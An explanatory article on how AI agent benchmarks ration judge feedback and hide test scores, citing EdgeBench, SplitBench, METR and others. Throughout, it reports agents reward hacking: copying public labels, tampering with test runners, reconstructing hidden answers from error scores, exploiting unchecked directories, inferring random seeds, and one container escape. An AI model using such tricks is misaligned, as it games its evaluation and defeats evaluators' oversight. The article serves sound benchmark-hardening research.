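# Feedback channels in agent evaluation: local tools, rationed judge submissions and hidden test scores

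## Why an agent's score may be shown, rationed or hidden

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open files, run programs and use the results to choose its next step. Researchers and developers test agents on tasks such as repairing a program or predicting a quantity from data. A run is one continuous attempt by an agent at one task, within a fixed limit on time or computing. The agent submits an artifact, such as code, a list of predictions, a proof, a document or a program that plays a game. A judge, which is a separate program, model or person, scores the artifact, and only the judge's score counts.

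Terms vary. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "trial" for a run and "grader" for a judge. It also separates what an agent writes from what it achieves. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Because an agent's behaviour varies between runs, Anthropic runs each task several times.

When the artifact is a program or a list of answers, the judge usually applies a test suite, a collection of cases that each pair an input with a way of checking the output. Evaluators often keep these cases out of the agent's workspace, as hidden tests, because a test suite is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the task's author wants. The author wants a program that works for its users, but nobody can score that directly, so the author scores a finite sample of cases. An agent that has the cases and their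 answers can work on those instead of the task, and its score then shows only how it does on those cases. NIST, the US standards agency, made a similar point in November 2025, when it said that a measurement's validity depends on the evaluator's intent, whether or not the model understood that its solution went against that intent.

Even when the tests are hidden, evaluators must decide how much the agent may learn about its score while it works. With local feedback, the agent can run its own checks in its workspace without limit. With gated feedback, it can also send artifacts to the judge, but there are limits on how often the judge answers and how much each answer contains. With unseen measurement, evaluators record further scores that the agent never sees.

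### An invented task

Suppose an agent must label each of 1,000 customer messages as a complaint or not. It can read every message, but only the judge has the correct labels. The agent's workspace also holds 200 similar messages with their labels, which it can use to test any method. During the run, the agent has a submission budget of 60 lists of labels, and for each list the judge returns the percentage of the 1,000 messages labeled correctly.

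Suppose the agent's method is right on 70% of all messages of this kind. Its score on any particular sample will usually differ somewhat from 70%, because some samples contain more hard messages than others. The typical size of this sampling error, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true accuracy and n is the number of cases. With p = 0.7, the standard error is about 3.2 percentage points on the 200 local cases and 1.4 points on the 1,000 hidden ones. About 95% of samples give a score within two standard errors of the true accuracy, so the local score would usually fall between 64% and 76%, and the hidden score between 67% and 73%.

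A gap between the local and hidden scores can arise by chance. If the agent has not used the 200 local labels to build or choose its method, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a method that scores 75% locally and 70% with the judge may have nothing wrong with it. Overfitting is an improvement on particular cases without an equal improvement on new cases of the same kind. For example, an agent that memorised the 200 local labels would score 100% on them and learn nothing about the other thousand.

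### When the agent can see all the scoring

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar experiment in *Chasing the Public Score*. The task was to make yes-or-no predictions from census records, with 600 training examples, 200 public cases whose labels the agent could read, and 200 private cases it could not read. In each round the agent rewrote its script, then the user reported the public score and asked for a better one. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each did five runs of up to ten rounds. All ten runs reached 100% on the public cases, while accuracy on the private cases stayed near 81%. At that accuracy the standard error on 200 cases is under 3 points, so chance cannot explain the 19-point gap.

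The same researchers then built 34 larger machine-learning tasks and collected 1,326 runs from 13 agents. In 403 of the runs (about 30%), the agent used the public labels as a shortcut, mostly by copying them into its output or training on them. This rate was measured while the user kept asking for a higher public score. Under stronger pressure, the first shortcut came earlier, moving from about round 20 to round 4 on average.

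Telling an agent not to exploit its score does not always work. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, an explicit warning cut the share of exploiting runs from 100% to 8.3%. But *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, reports that several such instructions made almost no difference to OpenAI's o3 model on one task. METR also found cheating more than 43 times as common on its RE-Bench tasks as on its HCAST tasks. It offers as a likely reason that the model could see the entire scoring function on the RE-Bench tasks, but adds that those tasks may be harder and ran with different supporting software, so the comparison is only suggestive. The failure of plain instructions is the better argument for hiding the scorer, because a measurement should not depend on a warning that works on one model and fails on another.

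Evaluators can also expose answers by accident. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that KernelBench, a test of fast GPU programs, left the correct results in GPU memory, where a submitted program could read them. In an experiment on recordings of Quran recitation, described in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), the reports of failed cases printed the expected answer beside the agent's own, and the coding agent Codex wrote those answers into its program. The paper concludes that a failure report may repeat inputs and predictions but never the right answers. It also concludes that the environment must be built to keep runs separate, because an instruction to the agent is not enough.

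An evaluation can keep its test cases secret while disclosing its goal. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents repeatedly improve programs. The researchers publish the objective, the constraints, the meaning of the metric, the time limits and the budget, but they keep the evaluator's source files private and use software to block any attempt by the agent to read them. In their experiments, giving the agent freedom over the judging as well inflated its score.

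### When the judge never answers

The opposite arrangement gives the agent no information from the judge. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) asks an agent to write a complete software project from an empty directory. The agent receives a product description and an "interface contract", which specifies the names, commands and error types that the tests rely on. It has two hours to build and test its work with its own tools. When it submits, the evaluation software copies its files into a fresh container with no network connection, adds the hidden tests and runs them. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. The software stores the judge's output for analysis and never returns it to the agent. If a scan finds a forbidden package in the submission, the agent gets one chance to correct that, but is still told nothing about the tests.

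This protocol gives the agent no score to fit its work to, which suits Yang and colleagues' question of whether an agent can deliver finished software from a description. The best of 18 combinations of model and supporting software solved 15 of the 17 tasks. Of the 121 failed submissions that the judge scored in full, 95 still passed at least 90% of the hidden tests, and one failed only a single test out of 388.

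Those near misses also show a drawback of hiding the verdict, which is that an agent must decide for itself when it has finished. The best combination used about 4 hours 13 minutes over all 17 tasks, or roughly 15 minutes a task, where the rules allowed two hours. A one-word reply of "fail" might have sent the agent back to look for the missing rule, or it might have changed nothing. We can't tell which from this protocol, because agents never get to respond to a verdict. Yang and colleagues answer that the description already states the required behaviour, so a careful agent could find the gap unaided. That is partly fair, but it relies heavily on the description.

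Task descriptions sometimes omit details that the tests depend on. Anthropic's guide mentions tasks that asked for a script without naming a file path, while the tests looked for it at one particular path. An agent could follow such a description correctly and still score zero, and without feedback from the judge it would have no way of noticing. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), which combines unrestricted local checks with rationed feedback from a judge, is based on the view that a benchmark without rich feedback leaves the agent guessing what the evaluation rewards and cannot measure learning.

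### Contest judges and leaderboards

The compromise between these extremes is older than AI agents. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute was already marking students' programs by computer when *Automatic graders for programming classes* (1960) appeared; the first batch of twenty took five minutes on an IBM 650. Stanford began using similar programs in 1961. *Automatic Grading Programs* (Forsythe and Wirth, 1965) includes the code of one that multiplied polynomials. This grader reported whether the student's answers were acceptable and also printed its own correct answers. This was safe because it generated new random data for each student and each run, so nobody could carry answers from one run to the next. Forsythe and Wirth nevertheless doubted the value of such precautions.

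Programming contests kept the automatic scoring but used fixed tests. *A Survey on Online Judge Systems and Their Applications* (Wasik, Antczak and colleagues, 2017) traces these contests to the International Collegiate Programming Contest, first held in 1970, and the International Olympiad in Informatics, first held in 1989. Contestants submit a program, and the system runs it on a predefined set of test cases within time and memory limits and returns a score. The name "online judge" dates from 2001. The olympiad gives more detailed feedback than the collegiate contest, because it awards partial scores instead of only marking a program correct or incorrect.

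The Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, added a second score that contestants could not see. Netflix offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement in its predictions of how customers would rate films. Contestants had to predict 2.8 million ratings, which Netflix had secretly split at random into a "quiz" set and a "test" set. *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010) describes the contest from inside one of the leading teams. A team could upload predictions once a day. The public leaderboard showed its average error on the quiz set, but only Netflix knew its error on the test set, which would decide the prize. At the close, Sill's team led the leaderboard with an error of 0.8553, against 0.8554 for its rival. Both scored 0.8567 on the test set, and the rival won because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

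Sill calls the influence of the quiz scores "teaching to the test". Both teams did slightly worse on the test set, for which they had never received scores. That fits Sill's description but does not prove it, since the test set may have contained slightly harder ratings. The final figures do show that nobody could tell who had won from the leaderboard's margin of 0.0001.

Kaggle, the largest host of machine-learning competitions, adopted the Netflix Prize's leaderboard and submission limits in much the same form, according to the University of Edinburgh course notes *Netflix Prize*. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, describes the procedure. Contestants receive the whole test set without labels and submit predictions for all of it. The server scores each submission separately on a public part and a private part of the test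 set, and contestants are not supposed to know which cases belong to which part. During the contest they see only the public score, which serves as gated feedback. The private score is an unseen measurement, released at the end to settle the ranking. Comparing the two scores gives an estimate of overfitting, and Roelofs and colleagues found little of it across 120 competitions.

### Fitting, luck and missing coverage

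An agent can score higher than it deserves even when the tests are hidden. The causes are easy to confuse because they all inflate the score.

An agent can use its scores to fit test cases that it cannot see. Suppose a list of labels in the complaint task scores 70.0%, or 700 right out of 1,000. The agent changes one label and submits again. If the score rises to 70.1%, the new label is correct, and if it falls to 69.9%, the old one was. Either way, the agent learns that message's label but nothing about complaints in general. Using earlier scores on the same hidden tests to choose the next submission is called adaptive reuse, and it becomes overfitting when the gain does not carry over to new messages. A submission budget limits how many labels an agent can learn this way. With 60 submissions, an agent that changes one label at a time can learn at most 59 of the 1,000.

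An agent can also gain from luck alone. Two agents with a true accuracy of 70% might score 71.5% and 68.5% on their only submissions, and a ranking would put one above the other even though they are equally accurate. A single agent can benefit in the same way by submitting many equally good lists of answers, because its best-so-far score, the highest that any submission has reached, can rise by chance but cannot fall. A larger test set reduces the effect of luck, but slowly, since halving the standard error takes four times as many cases.

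The remaining problem is that the tests may never have covered what the author wanted. Zhu and colleagues examined ten widely used agent benchmarks and found that in seven of them a passing result did not reliably indicate success. SWE-bench Verified asks agents to repair real software faults, but some incorrect repairs passed its tests, and 24% of the top 50 places on its leaderboard were wrong as a result. KernelBench overestimated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points because its random inputs left out too many kinds of case. Wasik and colleagues report the same fault in both of the major programming contests, citing problems on which generally incorrect algorithms still score very well.

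If all 1,200 messages in the complaint task were in English but the author meant to use the method on messages in any language, an agent could score 95% without overfitting to the hidden labels or getting lucky, and still fail on messages in Spanish. Neither a smaller submission budget nor another thousand English messages would reveal this failure.

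## Three channels: local tools, the judge and unseen measurement

Four questions tell the channels apart: who computes the result, on which cases, who sees it, and how often.

| | Local feedback | Gated feedback | Unseen measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who computes it | The agent, with tools in its workspace | The judge | The judge |
| On which cases | Cases the agent holds or makes up | Hidden tests | Hidden tests, either the same ones or a separate set |
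| Who sees it | The agent | The agent and the evaluators | The evaluators only |
| How often | As often as time and computing allow | When the agent submits, within limits | Whenever the evaluators choose |

In the complaint task, accuracy on the 200 labeled messages is local feedback, and the percentage the judge returns for the 1,000 others is gated feedback. If the evaluators also scored the agent's current list every half hour without showing the agent the results, those scores would be unseen measurement, even though the same judge would compute them on the same 1,000 messages.

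An agent can fit its work to a score only if it sees that score. An unseen score can reveal overfitting only if it is computed on different cases from the gated feedback. Netflix kept its test set separate from its quiz set, so the final error on the test set was a check on the quiz error. If the unseen score and the gated feedback use the same cases, an agent that has fitted those cases will do well on both.

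### How a run works in EdgeBench

*EdgeBench*, published in July 2026 by Seed, the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance, uses all three channels. Seed looked for tasks that reward continued work and that no current agent can complete perfectly. It chose 134 and gives an agent at least 12 hours on each. Human experts needed an average of 57 hours per task, among the tasks for which Seed recorded their times.

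The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and programs. This work container holds the task's documents, any starting code and the tools for local checks. The hidden tests and grading scripts are in a separate judge container, which the agent cannot open.

To get a score, the agent sends its current artifact to a judge server that runs outside the work container. The server authenticates the request, which ties it to one run and keeps the agent away from privileged records such as the unseen scores. It also enforces the submission budget and cooldown, then queues the artifact. When the artifact's turn comes, the server starts a temporary judge container, copies the artifact into it, runs the hidden tests and reads the result. It then destroys the container, so nothing the submitted code wrote there remains for the next submission. The agent can keep working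 while it waits for a long evaluation.

The task's author decides what the server sends back. It may be a pass rate, a score, a verdict on each test or a diagnosis, and ByteDance Seed's announcement of *EdgeBench* also mentions hints for improvement. One task asks the agent to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves, and the judge scores it in five parts. Two waveforms count for 15% each, two spectrograms (plots of how a signal's frequencies change over time) for 20% each, and the speed and separation of the two colliding objects for 30%. An agent that receives the score for each part can see which part of its analysis is weakest and how much fixing that part would raise its total score.

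The evaluation software also takes its own snapshots of the workspace at fixed intervals and scores them with the hidden judge, but never shows the agent the results. Without these snapshots, an agent that improved its program steadily for five hours before submitting it would seem to have made no progress and then improved suddenly. The software restarts agents that crash and discourages agents from quitting early. This matters for a benchmark about long work because agents left to themselves may stop early, as Yang and colleagues' agents did.

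In one gravitational-wave run that ByteDance Seed describes, the software took a snapshot every 30 minutes, 23 in all, and the agent made 224 submissions with a two-minute cooldown. ByteDance Seed counts all 247 results together when it reports how the best score rose during the run, so a version of the program that the agent never chose to submit could in principle set the best score.

The snapshots are a good record of when an artifact improved. But the judge that evaluates them has also been giving the agent feedback all along, so they are a poor check on overfitting unless the judge draws new cases each time.

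### The argument for a fast loop and a slow one

ByteDance Seed justifies this arrangement by comparing it with engineering and research. An engineer tests and revises constantly, but gets feedback much less often from a client, a peer reviewer or a system in actual use. Local testing allows rapid progress, and the slower outside feedback provides what ByteDance Seed calls "authoritative calibration". This outside feedback guards against overfitting to the visible checks and exposes failures that the developer's own tests miss.

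The point about calibration is correct. An agent that scores lower with the judge than on its own labeled messages has evidence that its local estimate may be too high, which it could not have gotten by testing on the same 200 messages again. The comparison with peer review is less exact. In the gravitational-wave run, the agent submitted about once every three minutes, so the judge differed from the local tools in its authority and hidden cases rather than in being slow.

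### The two loops in six kinds of task

EdgeBench applies the same design to six families of task, with quite different tools on each side.

| Task family | Tasks | What the agent can use locally | What the judge adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and machine learning | 39 | Development data and validators | Data or conditions the agent has not seen |
| Software | 36 | Tests, and profilers that measure where a program spends its time | Hidden tests, often with a score for speed |
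| Combinatorial optimization | 19 | A local tester | Problems generated from hidden seeds |
| Professional work | 19 | The source material and the agent's own checks | A private rubric, often with several rounds of critique |
| Formal mathematics | 13 | A proof checker | A check of everything the proof depends on |
| Games and simulators | 8 | Play or practice games | The score that counts |

In the science, software and optimization tasks, the judge mostly runs the same kind of check that the agent can run locally, but on different cases. How well the local result predicts the judge's result depends on how similar the cases are. Some EdgeBench tasks deliberately make the judge's cases unlike the local ones. In one, the agent predicts how batteries wear out, and the judge uses unseen batteries whose operating conditions and calibration differ from those in the training data. The agent can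 prepare for this change, but its local score cannot measure how well it has done so.

In other tasks, the agent cannot compute a local score. In one, it must decide whether two product listings describe the same item, and it gets no correct answers to practice on. In another, it must rewrite git, a program for tracking changes to code, in a different programming language. It can read the original source code but cannot compile it, so it cannot compare the two programs' output.

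Professional work depends most on the judge. One task asks for five parallel English examination papers and a table showing how far they overlap. The agent can count the repeated questions itself, but the judge assesses the papers' quality against a private rubric. In many of these tasks, the judge returns critiques over several rounds, imitating a client who reviews drafts. A tight limit on submissions would probably hinder an agent more here than in a software task, where it can learn a good deal about quality from its own tests.

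### SplitBench and the code that keeps acting

Even when the judge runs in a separate container, a program can interfere with its own test, because the judge usually has to run the program to test it. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. An agent can add a configuration file that the testing program loads automatically and that overwrites the outcome of every test, so the reported results are false even though the tests are correct.

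Their framework, SplitBench, therefore separates running the agent's code from deciding whether it passes, and keeps both apart from the agent's workspace. Once the agent has stopped, SplitBench collects the files the agent changed, but only from directories meant to hold its work. It copies them onto a fresh version of the original environment, in a container with no network connection. A small program called an adapter runs the agent's code there on the test inputs and returns the outputs. The Oracle, a trusted component outside the container, holds the expected answers, compares them with the outputs and decides whether the code passes.

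One task, for instance, asks the agent to extend a small scripting language so that the expression `"abcdef"[::2]` gives "ace". The usual test evaluates the expression and checks the answer in the same place, where the agent's code can tamper with both steps. In SplitBench, the container receives the expression and returns a value, which the Oracle compares with the expected answer. The Oracle never sends that answer to the container, so even if the agent's code takes over the whole container, it must still return "ace" and gains nothing by reporting that every test passed.

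SplitBench also gives each case (one test or a group of related tests) its own copy of the container. Houlamy and colleagues saw the need for this when they converted a task that asks for a single file that works as both a Python and a C program. The original tests ran both versions in one environment, so the Python version could replace the compiled C program with one that just printed the expected answer.

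The Oracle returns results only to the people running the evaluation, never to the agent, so SplitBench has local feedback and unseen measurement but no gated feedback. This also makes it more secure. The agent's code reads the test inputs while it runs, but by then the agent has stopped, and the container has no connection through which the code could pass them on. In EdgeBench, the agent's submission shares a container with the hidden tests while the agent is still working. Code that managed to read a test might send information back through its own score, for example by failing on purpose when a certain answer is "yes". ByteDance Seed makes this harder by filtering submissions and checking files for tampering, but there will always be some route of this kind if the judge returns feedback.

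SplitBench's strictness limits the tasks it can handle. Houlamy and colleagues exclude tasks with a speed target, because the agent's code controls everything in the container where it runs. They also exclude tasks whose result is a running service. EdgeBench has several tasks that reward speed, including one scored on searches per second, so it could not adopt SplitBench's design unchanged.

### What separate containers can and cannot prevent

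Running the agent and the judge in separate containers prevents the agent from opening the hidden tests, editing the grading scripts or leaving a program running that interferes with the judge. In one attack on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, an agent replaced a download tool that the test setup later called, and the replacement installed a test program that always reported success. SplitBench does not copy the altered tool to the judge's container, because the tool is outside the directories SplitBench collects files from.

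Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, a benchmark of longer programming tasks. When SplitBench and the original graders judged the same files, they agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons, so the split hardly changes the verdict on ordinary work. The team also tried 429 attacks written for particular tasks. The original graders accepted 230 of them and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result is weaker evidence, because the team admitted a converted task to the study only after it rejected its attacks. The 230 accepted attacks are more informative because they show how easily an agent's code can corrupt the usual way of grading.

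A better test of SplitBench came afterwards, when Claude Opus 5.5 attacked the converted tasks. In the harder version, it could read all the grading code but not the hidden answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of Claude's 168 completed attempts. Of the 42 that passed, 33 exploited weak tests that came with the original task, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself. The instructions forbade Claude from trying to break out of its container, so the test did not cover escapes.

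One of those weak tests was for a task that asked how many tokens (the units of text a language model reads) a dataset contained. The test checked only that the right number appeared somewhere in the agent's file. An attacking agent passed by writing a file containing every number below ten million. This method would have worked however secure the Oracle was, because the flaw was in what the test checked.

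In three other attempts, the agent's code took over the adapter and supplied the expected outcome by other means. One task was to make a software library reject values that contain line breaks. The agent left the library unchanged and wrote code that replaced the adapter's function with one that reported a rejection when it found a line break. The Oracle receives the returned values but no information about how the code produced them.

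Moving the judge into its own clean container protects much less if the judge still reaches its verdict where the agent's code runs. Houlamy and colleagues cite an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, who tested this setup and repeatedly strengthened the judge. The strongest attacker that could read the judge's code still succeeded in 63% of its attempts.

A careless rule about which files to trust can also defeat the separation. While developing EdgeBench, ByteDance Seed built a task whose checks for cheating skipped a directory assumed to be safe. An agent moved a forbidden shortcut into that directory and solved 82 of the 84 hidden cases, scoring 0.980, while the best submission that followed the intended method scored 0.121.

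Answers may also be available outside both containers. On a stock-market task, an agent tried to search the web for the target data and failed only because ByteDance Seed had cut off its network access. The containers must also be secure. Houlamy and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents used a publicly known Linux flaw to escape a container and take control of the machine running it.

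### Cases that strain the definitions

Lean is a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. EdgeBench's formal mathematics tasks use Lean or a similar system called Coq, and the agent can run the checker whenever it likes. By the four questions this is local feedback, yet it is as authoritative as the judge's, because a valid proof is valid on any machine. The agent has nothing to overfit, because there is no larger set of cases to which the proof must generalize. The judge still has to check that the agent proved the statement it received and did not rely on an unproved step. In EdgeBench a theorem counts only if everything it depends on has a complete proof. Lean can list the assumptions behind a theorem, so a careful agent can do most of this checking itself. The argument for a slower, more authoritative loop is therefore weak here, and an agent with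 very few submissions would lose little.

A game can serve as both the workspace and the judge. In three of EdgeBench's eight games, the agent plays a text adventure by sending commands and reading the replies, and its result is the highest score it reaches. Because the game computes that score, the agent gets the judge's feedback during play rather than after submitting a finished artifact. The rest of the story and the solutions to its puzzles remain hidden, so the agent still has something to discover. It can overfit if the evaluators want to measure its skill at adventure games in general, because one story is a very small sample. This isn't a concern if they only want to know how far it gets in this particular adventure, since the score is then the goal itself.

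In the other five games, the agent writes a program that plays for it, and the channels again give different results. In the dungeon game NetHack, each run generates a new dungeon. Practice games use the same scoring rules as the judge's games, but a program that does well in one dungeon may do badly in the next.

Tests that the agent writes itself provide limited local feedback, because the agent supplies both the inputs and the expected answers. They can show that a program fails to do what the agent intended, but not that the agent intended the wrong thing. For example, an agent that does not regard sarcastic praise as a complaint will label such messages as non-complaints in its tests, and its program will pass them.

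Such tests can also end up in the judge. In 1,374 comparisons by Houlamy and colleagues, the two graders disagreed 18 times. In 12 of these cases, the agent had either changed the project's test files to suit its own code or added tests that did not compile. SplitBench used the original tests, while the original grader ran the test files the agent left. A grader that runs the agent's test files lets the agent influence its own grade. This can also hurt the agent, since a broken test may fail a working program.

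A judge that reuses a random seed is the hardest case for these definitions. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of "random" events in a simulation, so the same program with the same seed normally gets the same score. An early version of EdgeBench's walking-robot task had this fault, and agents inferred the seed and tuned their programs to it. An agent that has the simulator and works out the seed can recreate the judge's test in its own workspace and practice on it without limit. The rationed, hidden test then becomes local feedback, even though the agent never opened the judge's container. A test therefore counts as hidden only if the agent can neither read its cases nor work them out.

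ByteDance Seed responded by judging such tasks on several hidden seeds. In SplitBench, the evaluators choose a secret seed for each run, and the Oracle uses it wherever the original test drew random inputs. An agent therefore cannot predict those inputs, even if it has read all the grading code.

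## How often the judge answers and how much it says

An agent can also work out hidden cases from the judge's answers. Evaluators limit this by capping the number of answers and choosing how much information each one contains. How much the agent can learn depends on the product of the two, so a strict limit on one can often make up for a loose limit on the other.

Information is usually measured in bits. One bit is the amount in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. If the judge can return m different answers, each answer carries at most log₂ m bits. After k submissions, the agent has learned at most k × log₂ m bits about the hidden tests, however it chose what to submit.

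### Counting bits in the complaint task

Suppose each of the 1,000 messages is equally likely to be a complaint or not. An agent that knows nothing about the labels then lacks 1,000 bits of information, one for each message. The table shows the most it could learn with its budget of 60 submissions.

| What the judge returns | Possible answers | Most bits per answer | Most bits from 60 submissions |
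|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 2 | 1 | 60 |
| Score to the nearest whole percent | 101 | 6.7 | 399 |
| Number right out of 1,000 | 1,001 | 10.0 | 598 |
| Right or wrong for each message | 2^1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000, all from the first |

If the judge returns a result for each message, the submission budget hardly matters. The agent can submit any list of labels, reverse the ones marked wrong, and score 100% on its second submission. If the judge only gives a yes or no, such as whether the list reached 75%, the agent needs at least 1,000 submissions to get the same information.

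These figures are upper limits, and an answer usually gives less information. An agent that is right on about 70% of messages expects a score near 700, give or take 14 or 15, so the exact score gives it about 6 bits instead of 10. An agent that changes one label at a time gets at most 1 bit per submission, because the score can only rise or fall by one.

The agent can use fewer submissions by changing several labels at once. Suppose a list scores 700, and the agent wants to check its labels for messages A, B, C and D. It reverses A, B and D, and the score falls to 699, so two of those three labels were right and one was wrong. It then restores the original list, reverses A, C and D, and again scores 699. Finally, it restores the list once more, reverses B, C and D, and scores 701, so only one of those three was right. The two scores of 699 mean that B and C are either both right or both wrong.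 A, B and D include one more right label than B, C and D, so A must be right and C wrong. B is therefore wrong too, and D is right. The agent has checked four labels with three submissions, and it can save more with larger groups.

Such tricks still have a limit. Each answer gives just under 10 bits, so obtaining 1,000 bits takes at least 101 submissions. With a budget of 60, an agent that starts with no information about the labels cannot be certain of recovering them all.

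A bit count measures how much an agent could learn from feedback, but it is a poor measure of how useful that information would be. One sentence pointing out that a program crashes on empty files may help more than 60 scores. The count is also useless for written diagnoses, because so many texts are possible that the maximum is enormous. Evaluators who give written feedback therefore have to control what information it draws on, for instance by keeping it from quoting the hidden cases.

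Making the judge's feedback less detailed doesn't do much to prevent guessing when there are only a few possible answers. If the right answer is one of 200 candidates, an agent told only "right" or "wrong" can identify it in at most 199 submissions. In one *EdgeBench* task, the agent must identify the building blocks of a polymer from its infrared spectrum. ByteDance Seed limits how often the agent can submit on this task to stop it from trying every candidate.

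### Rebuilding the answers to a fluid-flow task

While developing the benchmark, ByteDance Seed saw an agent reconstruct hidden answers. The agent had to write a program that simulates a fluid flowing past a cylinder, and the judge tested the program on flow conditions the agent had not seen. For each case, the judge returned the absolute error, the size of the difference between the prediction and the right answer.

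An agent can work out the hidden answers from such errors with simple arithmetic. Suppose one hidden value is −2.5. The agent predicts 0 and the judge returns an error of 2.5, so the value is either 2.5 or −2.5. The agent then predicts 2.5 and the judge returns an error of 5, so the value is −2.5. When one error summarises many values, the agent needs more submissions. Each adds an equation, and with enough equations the agent can solve for the values.

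According to *EdgeBench*, an agent on a fluid simulation task made more than 400 submissions, treated the errors as equations and stored the recovered answers in a lookup table. The table scored 1.000, while the best submission that used a physics model scored 0.165. The table's score therefore did not measure whether the agent could simulate a fluid.

This finding came from development, so it does not affect the benchmark's published results. ByteDance Seed revised or dropped the affected tasks, removed or aggregated feedback that could reveal hidden targets, and enforced submission budgets and cooldowns. It acknowledges that these controls do not stop every such attack.

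Aggregating the feedback is probably the most important of these remedies for the fluid-flow task. A two-minute cooldown would have achieved little, since 400 submissions at that rate take 13 hours and 20 minutes, only slightly longer than a 12-hour run. If the judge had instead returned a single score to three decimals, 400 answers would have given the agent at most 4,000 bits, enough to encode about 300 four-digit numbers.

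### Budgets, cooldowns and prices

A cooldown limits the rate of submissions, so the total it allows grows with the length of the run. With a 120-second cooldown, an agent can make about 360 submissions in 12 hours. In the complaint task, an agent that starts at 70% and tests one label at a time would correct about 18 wrong labels with 60 submissions and gain 1.8 points. With 360, it would correct about 108 and gain 10.8 points, without getting any better at recognising complaints.

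A small fixed budget of submissions is much stricter. *WILDROADBENCH* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent five hours and five submissions to build a program that finds cracks, potholes and other road damage in drone photographs. The judge runs each submitted program on 1,061 hidden photographs and returns one score for how well it located the damage, with no breakdown by photograph or type of damage. If the agent sees scores to four decimals, as published, the five scores together carry at most 66 bits of information.

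In the design Liu and colleagues describe, the judge is the only channel through which information about the hidden photographs may leak. However, one agent found and used an exposed copy of the hidden set, and the team disqualified the run. A bit count covers only what the judge returns, so it does not protect against leaks elsewhere.

The fifth submission also ends the run in this benchmark, so an agent that uses up its submissions quickly loses the rest of its working time. Nine of the 15 runs on the leaderboard used all five submissions, and these runs lasted between 16 minutes and 3 hours 45 minutes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the shortest of them and left more than four and a half hours unused. It scored 0.0958 on its first three submissions and 0.1478 on the last two, so three of the five repeated the previous score.

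*Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) limits both how many submissions an agent can make and how often it can make them. The benchmark gives agents 12 or 24 hours to improve the software that trains and runs AI models. A trusted program called the Controller receives each submission and enforces the limits, which vary by task. It also uses a language model to check whether the submission breaks the task's rules. If the submission breaks a rule, the agent receives the reason but no score. Otherwise the judge runs its private tests and returns a score, a status and any diagnostics that the task permits.

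The Controller can give detailed reasons for a rejection without revealing anything about the hidden cases, because the private tests have not run yet. In one task, Claude and DeepSeek each performed two steps of a calculation in the wrong order. Their programs passed the public tests, but the Controller rejected them for breaking the instructions. Hu and colleagues report that agents either corrected rejected work or returned to an earlier version.

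An evaluation can count the judge's running time against the agent's time for the task instead of setting a fixed limit on submissions. *BOXBOX* (Tan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this when testing agents on making real software projects run faster. The agent chooses when to submit, but if the judge needed ten minutes, six submissions would use up an hour. Tan and colleagues date each score to the start of its evaluation, so a slow judge does not make an improvement seem to have come later than it did.

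Waiting for the judge protects the hidden tests only if judging is slow. If judging takes ten seconds, an agent could make 360 submissions in an hour. The agent also loses less time if it can keep working while it waits, as ByteDance Seed allows for long evaluations.

*EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) limits the total amount of testing. The agent writes a program that controls something in a simulator, such as a car or a walking robot, and can test it for a total of 128 episodes, each of which is one complete attempt by the program. The agent can divide the episodes as it likes, for instance by testing 128 versions once each or eight versions 16 times each. The average of 16 episodes has a quarter of the standard error of a single episode, so the agent has to choose between trying more ideas and measuring each one more accurately.

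The server returns detailed feedback on these episodes, including the program's score, a record of its movements and sometimes a video. This does not compromise the final result, which comes from other episodes. After the run, the server uses 16 hidden cases to choose the best version and 32 more to score it. The agent learns nothing about those 48 cases except what they have in common with the training episodes. Evaluators who can generate plenty of cases can therefore give detailed feedback on some and keep others hidden.

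Evaluators can also set separate budgets for two kinds of feedback, as in *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026). An agent writes a program to play a game against programs that human contestants wrote in earlier years. It has 128 units for small matches, which use one unit per opponent, and it chooses the opponents. It can also request 16 full evaluations, in which its program plays the whole pool of 44 to 323 opponents, depending on the game. A small match returns a detailed replay, which helps the agent see why its program lost. A full evaluation returns a rating, a rank and the outcome against each opponent, which shows whether a change helped overall.

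If replays and progress measurements shared one budget, an agent would have to give up some measurements to get more replays. Separate budgets avoid this, but the agent can still learn a lot, since the outcomes against 323 opponents could carry 323 bits even if each were only a win or a loss. That is acceptable if the aim is to beat this particular pool, but it would be a problem if the evaluators wanted to know how the program would do against new opponents.

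### Reasons for rationing the judge

Evaluators have several reasons to ration feedback, and a limit that suits one may do nothing for another.

Judging can use more computing than the agent's work. Hu and colleagues allotted 6,768 GPU-hours to the judge in their main experiment and 4,320 to the agents' workspaces. On one task the judge had seven GPUs and the agent had one. Charging for time or computing is a sensible way to limit costs, but reducing the detail doesn't help, because the judge must run the same tests whether it returns one word or a full report. In this experiment, however, the judge's GPUs were reserved for the whole run, so fewer submissions would not have reduced the allotment. Rationing saves money only when several runs share a judge or when evaluators pay for each test.

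Clients and reviewers respond rarely but usually explain their answers, so a realistic judge would accept few submissions and give detailed feedback on each.

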